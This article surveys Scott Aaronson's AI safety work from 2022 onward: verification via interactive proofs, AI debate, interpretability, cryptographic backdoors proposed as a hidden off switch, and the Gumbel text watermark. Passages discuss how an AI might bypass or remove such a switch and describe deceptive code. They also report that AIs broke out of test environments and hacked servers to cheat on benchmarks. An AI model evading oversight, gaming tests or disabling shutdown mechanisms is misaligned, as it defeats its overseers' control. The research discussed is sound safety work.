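# Scott Aaronson's "OpenAI!" post and the AI safety work that followed

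## The June 2022 post and Aaronson's views on AI risk

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who has spent about 25 years studying what quantum computers can and cannot do. He has written the blog Shtetl-Optimized since 2005. In a post titled *OpenAI!* on 17 June 2022, he announced a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the text model GPT-3 and the image model DALL-E 2.

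Aaronson studies computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how much time, memory or interaction it takes to solve a problem or check a solution. His task at OpenAI was to find out what, if anything, this theory could contribute to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He wrote that he did not know the answer. He listed three possible research topics, including how a weak agent might verify the behaviour of a stronger one, but had not yet chosen between them.

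### How the leave came about

The offer began with an exchange in the blog's comment section. Several readers asked Aaronson what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated this as an amusing hypothetical and replied that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that someone could answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on subjects just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether his interest was serious.

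Aaronson had doubts at first. In April 2023 he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he had wondered why OpenAI wanted a quantum computing theorist whose only training in AI was a year or two of graduate school around 2000. Conversations with Leike and others persuaded him.

Aaronson wrote that he would work mostly from home in Texas, for family reasons, and travel to San Francisco occasionally. He would keep 30% of his time for UT Austin's Quantum Information Center and his students and postdocs. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so he told readers to expect general thoughts about AI safety and no proprietary information. He planned to return to full-time quantum work after the year at OpenAI.

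That plan changed. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk written up in December 2025, Aaronson (2025) said he spent a two-year leave on what used to be OpenAI's Superalignment team. Counting from June 2022, the leave ended around mid-2024. A three-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, then paid for a group at UT Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment.

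### Why he went in 2022 and not earlier

Aaronson had known the case for worrying about superhuman AI since about 2005, mainly through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had for years urged people to drop other work and prevent an AI catastrophe. Aaronson kept his distance from the subject, and in 2008 published a post called "The Singularity Is Far". He thought the danger was possible, and told Filan that he saw no reason why the human brain should be the limit of intelligence that physics allows. But in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson (2022) supposed for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI might one day kill everyone, and asked what anyone wanted him to do about it.

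Aaronson based that question on a principle his audience of effective altruists already held, that a problem has to be tractable as well as important before it makes sense to work on it. His test for tractability was whether a field had experiments or, failing those, a rigorous mathematical theory. A science needs one or the other to make progress, because researchers can use either to find out that they have taken a wrong path. Quantum computing long had theorems but almost no machines, while deep learning had masses of data but little theory to explain its success. In his view, alignment had spent years with neither experiments nor theory, and a field in that position risks working on whatever its influential leaders call important.

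By 2022 he thought both gaps had begun to close. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 did not themselves threaten civilization, but researchers could test safety measures on them. He credited Paul Christiano, a former student of his at MIT, with progress on the theory. Christiano had left quantum computing for AI safety, helped start OpenAI's safety group and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Aaronson thought the resulting theory was as primitive as the Web in 1992, and saw a good deal of room to build on it.

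This argument is about where a scientist can do useful work, and it has little bearing on how large the danger is. The worst risks could be ones that no safe experiment can test. Aaronson later expressed a version of this worry in his 2025 talk, where he called the field's progress almost entirely empirical and described the fear that methods supported only by experience will fail against a superintelligence.

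### One continuum of worries

When Aaronson began reading about AI safety, he found two camps that accused each other of missing the point. One worried mostly about machine learning that perpetuates racial and gender bias, the other about superhuman AI that destroys the world. In the June post, he described them as two extremes on a single continuum. He argued that people who learn to align today's systems, and who keep testing their ideas against reality, will have a better chance of aligning much stronger ones, though he acknowledged that this belief might be naïve.

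Some of the post's readers doubted its picture of the more distant risks from AI. Peter Gerdes wrote in the comments that the alignment paradigm rests on a dangerous anthropomorphism because it assumes that an AI has something like global beliefs. He expected messier failures, such as a system for choosing audit targets that learns a bias against a certain type of person. He preferred research on making systems intelligible and measuring when people can rely on them. If he was right, a theory of aligning an AI's preferences with human ones would address the wrong failure, even if it connected well to present harms.

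Filan raised the objection from the other side. Sceptics of Aaronson's kind of research hold that the frightening problems appear only in systems clever enough to anticipate and deceive their overseers, or in systems whose work people cannot easily evaluate. They doubt that stopping students from cheating with GPT would teach anyone about such systems.

Aaronson answered that developers who cannot keep a chatbot from giving bomb-making advice have little hope of aligning a superhuman intelligence. He compared AI safety work to research on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Researchers have solved many problems that seem to be necessary steps toward the answer, without knowing how much work remains. He also argued that if present systems lead to a truly dangerous AI, present safety measures should also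 lead to the ones that AI would require, and that if present systems don't lead there, there may be less to worry about.

The second half of that argument is weaker than the first, because a dangerous system could arrive by another route, and without this line people would be less prepared for an equally large danger. But the first half assumes that safety methods carry over from one generation of systems to the next, as capabilities do.

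### The disagreement with Yudkowsky

Two weeks before Aaronson's announcement, Yudkowsky had published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay arguing that humanity had ignored early warnings and was almost certainly doomed. Yudkowsky saw almost no promising directions in safety research. He could object to any proposed strategy on the grounds that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see through it and play along while plotting against its makers.

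Aaronson found the timing ironic. For about fifteen years, Yudkowsky had called on everyone to work on the problem while Aaronson held back. Now Yudkowsky despaired of getting anywhere, and Aaronson had grown steadily more optimistic. Filan thought Aaronson overstated the reversal, because Yudkowsky's advice to "die with dignity" still meant trying to solve the problem. Aaronson accepted the correction. He said that by Yudkowsky's reckoning, even raising the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% would be worth the effort, but that many people without Yudkowsky's detachment would give up.

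Both men favoured doing the research, but they disagreed about its prospects and about how far AI outranked other dangers. Aaronson told Filan in 2023 that AI was one ingredient in a "stew of worries" that also included climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and authoritarian government. He did not think AI dominated the others.

### Criticisms of the decision

Within a day of the announcement, Aaronson added an update to answer two criticisms from social media. The first was that he had waited until AI safety was respectable and high-status. He admitted that he had kept his distance until he could point to GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, but thought he had principled reasons. He could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so the best time to enter a fringe subject was arguably when one could foresee its path into the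 mainstream. He had entered quantum computing that way as a teenager in the mid-1990s, and many physicists of the 1930s had treated nuclear chain reactions the same way. A looser standard might have led him to the right answer about AI sooner, but it would also have let in many dubious worries. He acknowledged that this defence might be self-serving.

The defence also depends on other people not having followed the same rule. Christiano moved into alignment well before the subject was respectable, and Aaronson names Christiano's early work as one of the two reasons the field had become worth joining. The rule is sensible enough for one scientist's career, but if the whole profession had followed it, there would have been no field to join in 2022.

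The other criticism was that OpenAI might want to be able to say that Scott Aaronson was working on the problem, and might care little about what its safety researchers found. Aaronson conceded that he could not prove this wrong. He said that the people he met at OpenAI had open-ended, detailed discussions of the questions with him, as they might if they were sincere, and that his work would have to be judged on its merits.

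### "Reform" alignment and gradual deception

In a lecture at UT Austin in November 2022, five months into his leave, Aaronson said he had never entirely subscribed to the "orthodox" alignment movement around Yudkowsky and now belonged to a "reform" version. He wanted a single scientific field to cover the entire spectrum of worries about AI, from existing systems to speculative ones, and to make progress that the wider AI community could recognise.

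Talking to Filan the next spring, Aaronson also objected on political grounds to the orthodox camp's emphasis on secrecy, which had helped keep him away. As he described it, an elite of rational people would have to get AI right without publishing. He argued that secrecy lets wrong assumptions go uncorrected and that the public would not accept such large decisions from a closed group. He granted that some AI project might eventually have to become secret, as American nuclear research did around 1939, but he wanted to delay that for as long as possible.

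In the same interview, Aaronson's main argument against expecting sudden doom was that the ability to deceive would more plausibly develop gradually, like every other ability people had watched AI acquire. Systems that deceive badly, or that fool some people but not others, would come before any system able to take over the world, and researchers could study them and learn what defences work. He said he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that the problem sounded impossible if AI instead went in a single step from harmless tools to systems that only pretend to be harmless and wait for their moment.

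As evidence, Aaronson cited someone's request that GPT write a sorting program that treated the number five differently, in a way that a person inspecting the code would not notice. The model wrote a condition named "not five" that tested whether the number was five. Aaronson judged this attempt at deception to be at a preschooler's level. He saw the same gradual development in mathematics, where GPT's errors looked like those in the thousand exams he had graded.

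On the opposing view, none of this is very reassuring, because a dangerous system capable of deception would hide its intentions, and years of helpful behaviour could not distinguish it from a safe one. Aaronson acknowledged that Yudkowsky would reason this way, and that no one could rule out an arbitrarily sharp turn to danger. Machine learning models had already shown abrupt jumps in ability as they grew. But if the turn came without warning, he said, people could have prevented it only by halting technological progress without a clear reason to give the world, and he doubted that the world would have agreed.

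Part of this case is about usefulness and part is about likelihood. Gradual deception would give researchers more to work on, but that isn't evidence that deception will be gradual. Later events did provide some evidence. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, from August 2026, Aaronson noted that several AIs had broken out of their testing environments and hacked into servers to steal data, the sort of thing people had once ridiculed Yudkowsky's circle for warning about. He added that so far they had done it to cheat on benchmark tests, not to pursue strange goals of their own. These cases fit his forecast of visible early failures, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones, since nobody can count the deceptions that succeed.

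### Mathematics as an alarm

Filan also asked what would move Aaronson into Yudkowsky's camp. One answer was an AI that deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet and covered its tracks. Another was a high enough score on a test he imagined, which would suggest danger. Smarter humans and smarter AIs would score higher on this test, and people could still recognise an answer better than any human could produce.

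Chess meets only part of this description, since computers had played it at a superhuman level for 25 years without alarming anyone. Open problems in mathematics seemed to him a little closer, because people can recognise a solution without knowing how to find one. His examples were the problems for which the mathematician Paul Erdős had offered money, the Riemann hypothesis, and P versus NP. If researchers could extrapolate the scores and see that the next models would enter a range they had already agreed to call dangerous, they would have an argument for an abrupt halt that anyone in government or business could follow.

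Three years later AI was solving such problems. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a question Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number grows only negligibly faster than *n*, and the model refuted this with a construction. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, by proving that smooth starting conditions can lead to a singularity in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

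On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlighted a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for as long as he had known her. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained it from the company's models, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) called P versus NP the remaining "Final Boss".

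Of the examples he gave Filan, only P versus NP remains entirely unsolved. It is harder to say whether the alarm has rung, because nobody had decided in advance what score would count as dangerous. Skill at proving theorems also doesn't show by itself that a system could or would plot against people. The results do show superhuman performance that humans can check, which he thought mathematics could make visible.

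### The post of September 2026

Aaronson still reacted as though an alarm had gone off, and he did so before the Riemann proof. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, posted on 15 September, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to ask to be woken up when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. Both had now happened. He described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated honestly for late 2026, and wrote it as a scream of about a hundred capital A's.

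Aaronson wrote in the post that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in their lifetimes, that he himself had been wrong, and that he would ask himself every day why. He had told Filan that AI was one worry among many, but he now saw no real uncertainty that the rest of people's lives would mostly revolve around it. He likened believing in the power of AI after Navier–Stokes to accepting Jesus after the Second Coming, and called it the "epistemic bare minimum". This counts against his 2022 defence of waiting for the mainstream.

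Yudkowsky's 2022 essay also claimed that doom is nearly certain and that safety research had no promising directions, but Aaronson endorsed neither claim. He wrote of "enormous uncertainty" about the future, which would depend on how far people succeed in directing AI's power toward human flourishing. He also urged mathematical researchers to move into alignment, advice that makes most sense if their work might matter. In August he had doubted that this was literally humanity's last year alive. He had not avoided the opposing case either. In February he had announced (Aaronson, 2026) that he would host a talk at UT Austin by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

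His late November posts are more agitated, but just as undecided about the outcome. On the 20th, in an anecdote about a leaking pipe, he reported that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to begin improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. On the 24th Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discussed proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. He hoped that a "terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world his children would be glad to live in. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that the past week resembled the start of an AI singularity as he had always imagined it. He hoped that it would stay confined to hard mathematics problems, and felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

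## What complexity theory was meant to contribute, and how far it got

In his June 2022 post, Aaronson listed three research topics: how a weak agent could verify the behaviour of a stronger one, how to learn in an environment where a wrong query is fatal, and what it means to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. OpenAI's alignment team was most interested in verification, where complexity theorists already had famous results.

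### A weak verifier and an untrusted prover

Most complexity theorists believe that finding a solution can be exponentially harder than recognising one. Machine learning has a smaller gap of the same kind, since a network can recognise cat pictures more easily than it can generate them. Aaronson wanted to know how far interaction could widen this gap, so that a judge of limited ability could check a much more capable system.

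The model for this contribution was IP = PSPACE, a 1990 theorem that two classes of problems are the same. IP is based on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover. It contains the problems whose answers the verifier can learn this way in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

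Aaronson illustrated this for Filan with a superintelligent alien visiting Earth. Besides beating everyone at chess, which would surprise nobody, the alien could prove to people that White has a winning strategy, or that the game is a draw, through a short conversation in which they did only small computations. People would not have to trust the alien, because its answers would almost certainly fail a check if the claim were false.

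The verifier's advantage comes from algebra. In a game of limited length, the claim that White wins means that White has a first move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a second move, and so on until checkmate. A computer can evaluate this claim with AND, OR and NOT gates, which work on the values 0 and 1. The protocol replaces the gates with polynomials that give the same answers on those values: *x* AND *y* becomes *xy*, NOT *x* becomes 1 − *x*, and *x* OR *y* becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. Unlike the gates, the polynomials can also take other numbers as inputs, and the protocol evaluates them in a large finite field, a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided.

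The verifier then removes the variables from the claim one at a time. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that it fits the previous answer, then replaces the variable with a random element of the field. A prover defending a false claim has to send a wrong polynomial, since the right one would not fit. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so in a field of about a million elements, a wrong polynomial of degree 10 has at most about a one in 100,000 chance of matching the right one at the random point. If they don't match, the error carries over to the next round. After the last round, the verifier has one value left to check, which it can compute alone.

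Every step of this needs a claim in mathematical form, and Aaronson had no way to put the claim that an AI loves humanity in that form. In his November 2022 lecture, he called this the heart of the problem with the approach. On weekly calls, he told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, about his more concrete projects. Sutskever encouraged them but said he really wanted to know the mathematical definition of goodness. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it. The following spring, he told Filan that he had never been able to make the link between interactive proofs and alignment more than an analogy. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, his 2025 talk, he still suggested that the missing definition might be 90% of the problem.

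### Debate between AIs

Debate avoids part of this difficulty by replacing the formal definition with a person's judgement. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs argue about an answer and narrow their dispute to a point simple enough for a person to judge. In the mathematical theory, the person is an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to small questions.

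Early debate protocols had a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can, with little computation, produce an argument whose flaw an honest opponent could find only by solving an intractable problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol that avoids this if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts do not overturn the conclusion.

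*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a research claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. One debater, Alice, lists papers that she says do. The other, Bob, can either choose one of them to dispute further or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If Alice lists 66 papers and the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it. At least 17 of her 66 therefore don't belong on the list, and Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of those at random. If she lists only 50, a single error could overturn the majority and Bob might have to check every paper to find it, so the protocol lets him win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

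The general measure of this sensitivity, *ρ*, is 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the votes. If the debate passes through *d* levels of sub-claims before a person judges, each run gives Bob at least a 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> chance of catching a lie. Three levels of 99 sub-claims produce almost a million claims at the bottom, yet about 300 runs give Bob a 99% chance of exposing a lie. On every individual question, honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed honesty only on average, and in a weaker sense.

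Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, so progress on harder problems will require assumptions about how people judge. The guarantees also hold only if people answer the small questions correctly and Alice has a stable way to divide up the claim. It isn't obvious that anyone can divide "this AI will be kind to people" in that way, so debate reduces the difficulty Aaronson ran into in 2022 but doesn't remove it.

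### Learning when a wrong query is fatal

Most theories of learning allow the learner to make mistakes and improve. Aaronson wanted a theory for environments in which some mistakes are final, and by November 2022 he was calling this "Minesweeper learning". In the game Minesweeper, the player uncovers squares on a grid. A safe square shows how many of its neighbours hide mines, and uncovering a mine ends the game. The player has to work out which squares are safe to uncover, then use the numbers they show to find more safe squares.

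Aaronson said in the lecture that optimal play in Minesweeper is known to be NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions computers can quickly check. There is therefore probably no efficient way to play perfectly on every board. But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and Aaronson knew of no results on how hard typical boards are. He also knew of no useful bound on a perfect player's chance of winning, given the size of the board and the number of randomly placed mines.

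A reader named Vanessa had pointed to related work in the comments on the June post. Near-optimal behaviour over long periods is NP-hard to compute in dangerous environments, while efficient methods exist for safe ones. Vanessa suggested that an agent could start from a policy known to be safe and gradually discover other safe actions. The drawback is that such an agent would never take a long-term risk.

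Aaronson did not know whether Minesweeper learning would apply directly to AI safety, and he appears not to have pursued it further. His 2025 talk surveys the problems where he thought theory had helped or might help, but does not include this one.

### What counts as an explanation

Aaronson had also hoped that his skills would suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He found it hard to contribute because nearly all the progress was empirical. In one experiment he admired, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt gave a language model a series of questions with false answers, which led it to answer later questions falsely too. They could still find a representation of the true answer in the network's inner layers. Nobody had a principled reason why the method should work, or knew whether it would work elsewhere.

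Aaronson had no advantage over OpenAI's hundreds of engineers in trying out such methods to see whether they worked. He told Filan that his niche turned out to be cryptographic tools that developers could put in or around a model. Of these, a text watermark got the furthest.

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) took a more theoretical approach to explanation. It tried to formalise heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it. For example, mathematicians estimate how often a pattern occurs among the prime numbers by treating the primes as if they were random.

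Aaronson commented on drafts of this work and thought the question fascinating in its own right, but Christiano always saw a stronger connection with alignment than Aaronson did. As Aaronson understood the reasoning, alignment requires interpretable AI, which requires an account of explanation and causality, so researchers should detour through philosophical problems that are thousands of years old. He did not see why this was the key to alignment, and thought the results might also make AI more capable.

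The right explanation also depends on what the questioner wants to know. A pebble falls because someone let go of it, because the Earth is nearby, or because spacetime is curved. Aaronson did not call the project hopeless, though. Mathematicians of the 1700s would probably have thought it hopeless to define mathematical proof, but logicians had done so by the early twentieth century.

ARC has since made progress on a narrower problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to calculate the average output of a simple layered network without running it on sample inputs. The method is substantially more efficient than sampling, but it applies to wide, untrained networks with random weights, so it does not yet explain anything a model has learned. The paper suggests that further work could make some kinds of training much more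 efficient, which fits Aaronson's remark about capabilities.

### A cryptographic off switch

A few months into his leave, Aaronson found another possible use for theory in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan-approval system. The company could plant a cryptographic backdoor, a behaviour that a secret input triggers and that nobody can feasibly find without the secret. It could then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

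Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor in any model if secure digital signatures exist. People who can only query the model cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who reads the model's weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

Hiding a backdoor from people who can see every weight is harder, and the proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer of random features. For networks with cosine units, the proof assumes the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography. For networks with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, the proof assumes the hardness of sparse PCA and the related planted clique problem. The planted clique problem is to find a large group of mutually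 connected points hidden in an otherwise random graph. In both constructions, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Some readers took the paper as bad news for interpretability, since it implies that inspecting a network may never reveal everything it does. Aaronson proposed using this limit for safety. The usual objection to an off switch is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would foresee it and disable it. He suggested training the AI with a backdoor that makes it shut down, or enter a safe mode, when it receives an input known only to its human overseers. Neither the AI nor a company that had obtained its weights should be able to find the switch.

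The main objection is that someone may be able to remove or bypass a backdoor without finding it. An AI might build a successor that lacks the backdoor, or block the response it triggers. Aaronson replied that an AI building a successor would face an alignment problem of its own. He also thought the hidden response should resemble something the AI might do in normal operation, which would make it harder to block safely. People would also have to keep the secret from the AI. In 2025 Aaronson still considered it an open problem even to define a backdoor that a model cannot remove without unacceptably damaging its own abilities.

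In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) reported that the lattice-based construction is flawed because people without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. They also planted backdoors in a class of deep networks, a problem Aaronson had called open in his 2022 lecture. Even with unlimited computing power, no one can reliably distinguish these networks from ones without backdoors.

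The proof requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The secret is a set of changes that the trainer can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. These changes do not give the network a new behaviour, such as shutting down, so they fall short of an off switch. Bogdanov and colleagues propose a different benign use for the secret, which is to prove who trained the model.

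### The group at UT Austin

Aaronson announced the grant for his UT Austin group in April 2025, in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. He already had two PhD students and several undergraduates working in this direction. The group would study interpretability, cryptographic backdoors and how models behave on inputs unlike their training data. Aaronson regards alignment itself as an example of this last problem, because a model that behaves well in tests may not after release.

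He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" to which alignment researchers could bring theoretical problems. Some of his students work closely with ARC, and Eric Neyman of ARC has brought Aaronson one such problem. The problem is how much the full record of a network's training would help someone understand the finished weights, and whether a short summary could replace that record. In Aaronson's possible counterexample, which uses RSA encryption, a short summary exists, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently without factoring a large number.

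One reader asked why theory should matter to alignment when experiments had driven most progress in AI. Aaronson expected theory to play a smaller role than experiment. But he repeated a good argument for wanting proofs, which Sutskever and others had made when he joined OpenAI: in safety work, "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025), funded by the grant, addresses a conjecture from ARC about random circuits and a property that almost none of them have. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a short explanation that a computer can quickly check, while 99% of random circuits have no such explanation. If this is true, rare behaviour leaves traces that interpretability researchers could hope to find; otherwise, inscrutable circuits may be common,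 including inside AI models.

ARC stated the conjecture for reversible logic circuits because random neural networks were hard to handle. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which random networks could replace the circuits. A suitable network has to give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, and this depends on the activation function *σ* that each unit applies to its input. If the network's values for two different inputs have correlation *k* at one layer, their correlation at the next layer is *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*k* + *c*<sub>2</sub>*k*² + …, where the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1.

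The first coefficient, *c*<sub>0</sub>, is zero only if *σ* averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh does, but ReLU does only if one subtracts 1/√(2π) from it. If *c*<sub>0</sub> is positive, even uncorrelated values become correlated at the next layer. If it is zero and *σ* is nonlinear, the correlation approaches zero as the network gets deeper, as long as the network is wide enough.

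Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a rare property of these networks to explain. A network has the property if no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. In his talk, Aaronson likened an all-negative output to an AI killing all humans. The paper makes it possible to ask ARC's question about neural networks but does not answer it. Aaronson doubts the conjecture because he suspects that a random network with such a property would usually have it for some totally inscrutable reason.

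## How the text watermark works

Aaronson's main project at OpenAI was a text watermark, a statistical signal in a model's choice of words that readers cannot see but someone with a key can detect. In his November 2022 lecture, he said that most misuses of GPT he could think of required hiding GPT's involvement. Students could hand in its essays as their own. Propagandists could fill every blog with plausible comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, without employing many trolls. Someone could use GPT to imitate another person's style and incriminate them. A reliable way to recognise GPT's text would make all of these harder.

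Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme. He explained in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that by the time he sat down to write one, the field seemed to have absorbed the idea and moved on. The details come from his talks and interviews, and from later papers that analyse the scheme.

### Why a log or a classifier was not enough

OpenAI ran GPT on its own servers, so it could have logged every output and searched the log whenever someone asked whether GPT had written a text. Aaronson told Filan that this would put users' privacy at risk. People edit what GPT writes, so the search would have to match fragments, and a clever person could submit fragments to learn what others used GPT for. A log also cannot separate text that only GPT would have produced from text that anyone might write, such as the first hundred prime numbers. Aaronson still wanted OpenAI to keep logs for criminal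 cases.

The other obvious approach was to train a classifier to tell human text from machine text. Edward Tian, a Princeton undergraduate, had released one called GPTZero, and OpenAI released its own in early 2023. Both did better than chance, but people found that such tools flagged parts of Shakespeare and the Bible as possibly machine-written. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) notes that non-native writers of English are also falsely accused more often. Aaronson expected classifiers to get worse, because language models are built to predict what a person would write.

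That forecast has not held up well. By August 2026 he was recommending Pangram, a detector that doesn't use watermarks, to colleagues who wanted to catch cheating students. According to an account one of his readers quoted, Pangram works because later training gives models strong preferences, which make their writing easier to recognise than GPT-3's. But unlike a classifier, a watermark can have an error rate that people can derive in advance.

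### Replacing the random choice

GPT reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token, given the text so far, and the server draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most likely token, which leaves no random choice for a watermark to use.

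Entropy measures how much choice there is of the next token. For tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, it is the sum of −*p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. It is zero if one token is certain, and ln 2 (about 0.69, or one bit) if two tokens are equally likely. GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99% after "The ball rolls down the", so the entropy there was close to zero.

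In autumn 2022, Aaronson realised that he could keep the probabilities unchanged and replace only the random draw. He used a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret key and an input into a number that looks random. Anyone with the key can recompute the number, but no efficient algorithm can tell the function's outputs from truly random ones without the key.

The resulting Gumbel scheme chooses each token in three steps:

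1. For each candidate token, take the *n*-gram that would end in it, meaning the previous *n* − 1 tokens followed by the candidate.
2. Apply the keyed function to this *n*-gram to get a number *r* between 0 and 1.
3. Choose the candidate with the largest value of *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>, where *p* is the probability the network gave it.

The exponent holds back unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of 1%, the scheme raises its *r* to the hundredth power, so it wins only if *r* is very close to 1. Here is an example with three candidates:

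| Token | Probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

The third token is chosen despite being the least likely, because its *r* is so high. Different preceding words would give the three tokens different *r* values, and the third would be chosen only 20% of the time.

### Why the probabilities stay the same

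The proof in Jeremy Goldwasser's *Watermarking Large Language Models* treats each *r* as a truly random number between 0 and 1. The token with the largest *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup> also has the smallest −ln *r* / *p*, since taking the logarithm preserves the order and changing the sign reverses it. This value exceeds *t* exactly when *r* is less than *e*<sup>−*pt*</sup>, which happens with probability *e*<sup>−*pt*</sup>. The value therefore has an exponential distribution with rate *p*, like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, on average *p* times per unit of time.

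The scheme chooses the token whose alarm rings first. The probability density for token *i*'s alarm ringing at time *t* is *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*e*<sup>−*p*<sub>*i*</sub>*t*</sup>, and the chance that another token *j*'s alarm has not rung by then is *e*<sup>−*p*<sub>*j*</sub>*t*</sup>. Multiplying the density for token *i* by this chance for every other token gives *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, because the probabilities in the exponents add to 1. Integrating over all times from zero onward gives *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the scheme chooses each token with exactly the probability the network assigned it.

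Statisticians call this rule the Gumbel-max trick. It is equivalent to adding −ln(−ln *r*), which follows the Gumbel distribution, to each token's ln *p* and choosing the token with the largest total.

### Detection without the prompt

The detector needs only the text and the key. For each *n*-gram in the text, it recomputes *r* and adds ln(1/(1 − *r*)) to a running score. It doesn't need the prompt or the network's probabilities, because *r* depends only on the *n*-gram and the key. Aaronson told a reader in 2026 that detecting the watermark without them was in some sense the main technical problem his scheme solved. If someone copies the middle of an answer without the question, the detector loses only the first few tokens, which lack a complete *n*-gram.

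In text without the watermark, each *r* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the score per token has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*. The winning token in the example has an *r* of 0.9, so it adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score.

The mean score is easiest to calculate when *m* tokens are equally likely. The scheme then picks the token with the largest of *m* random numbers, and the mean score is the harmonic number *H*<sub>*m*</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. This is 1.5 for two options and about 2.08 for four. When only one token is possible, the mean is 1, the same as in unwatermarked text, so that token provides no evidence of the watermark.

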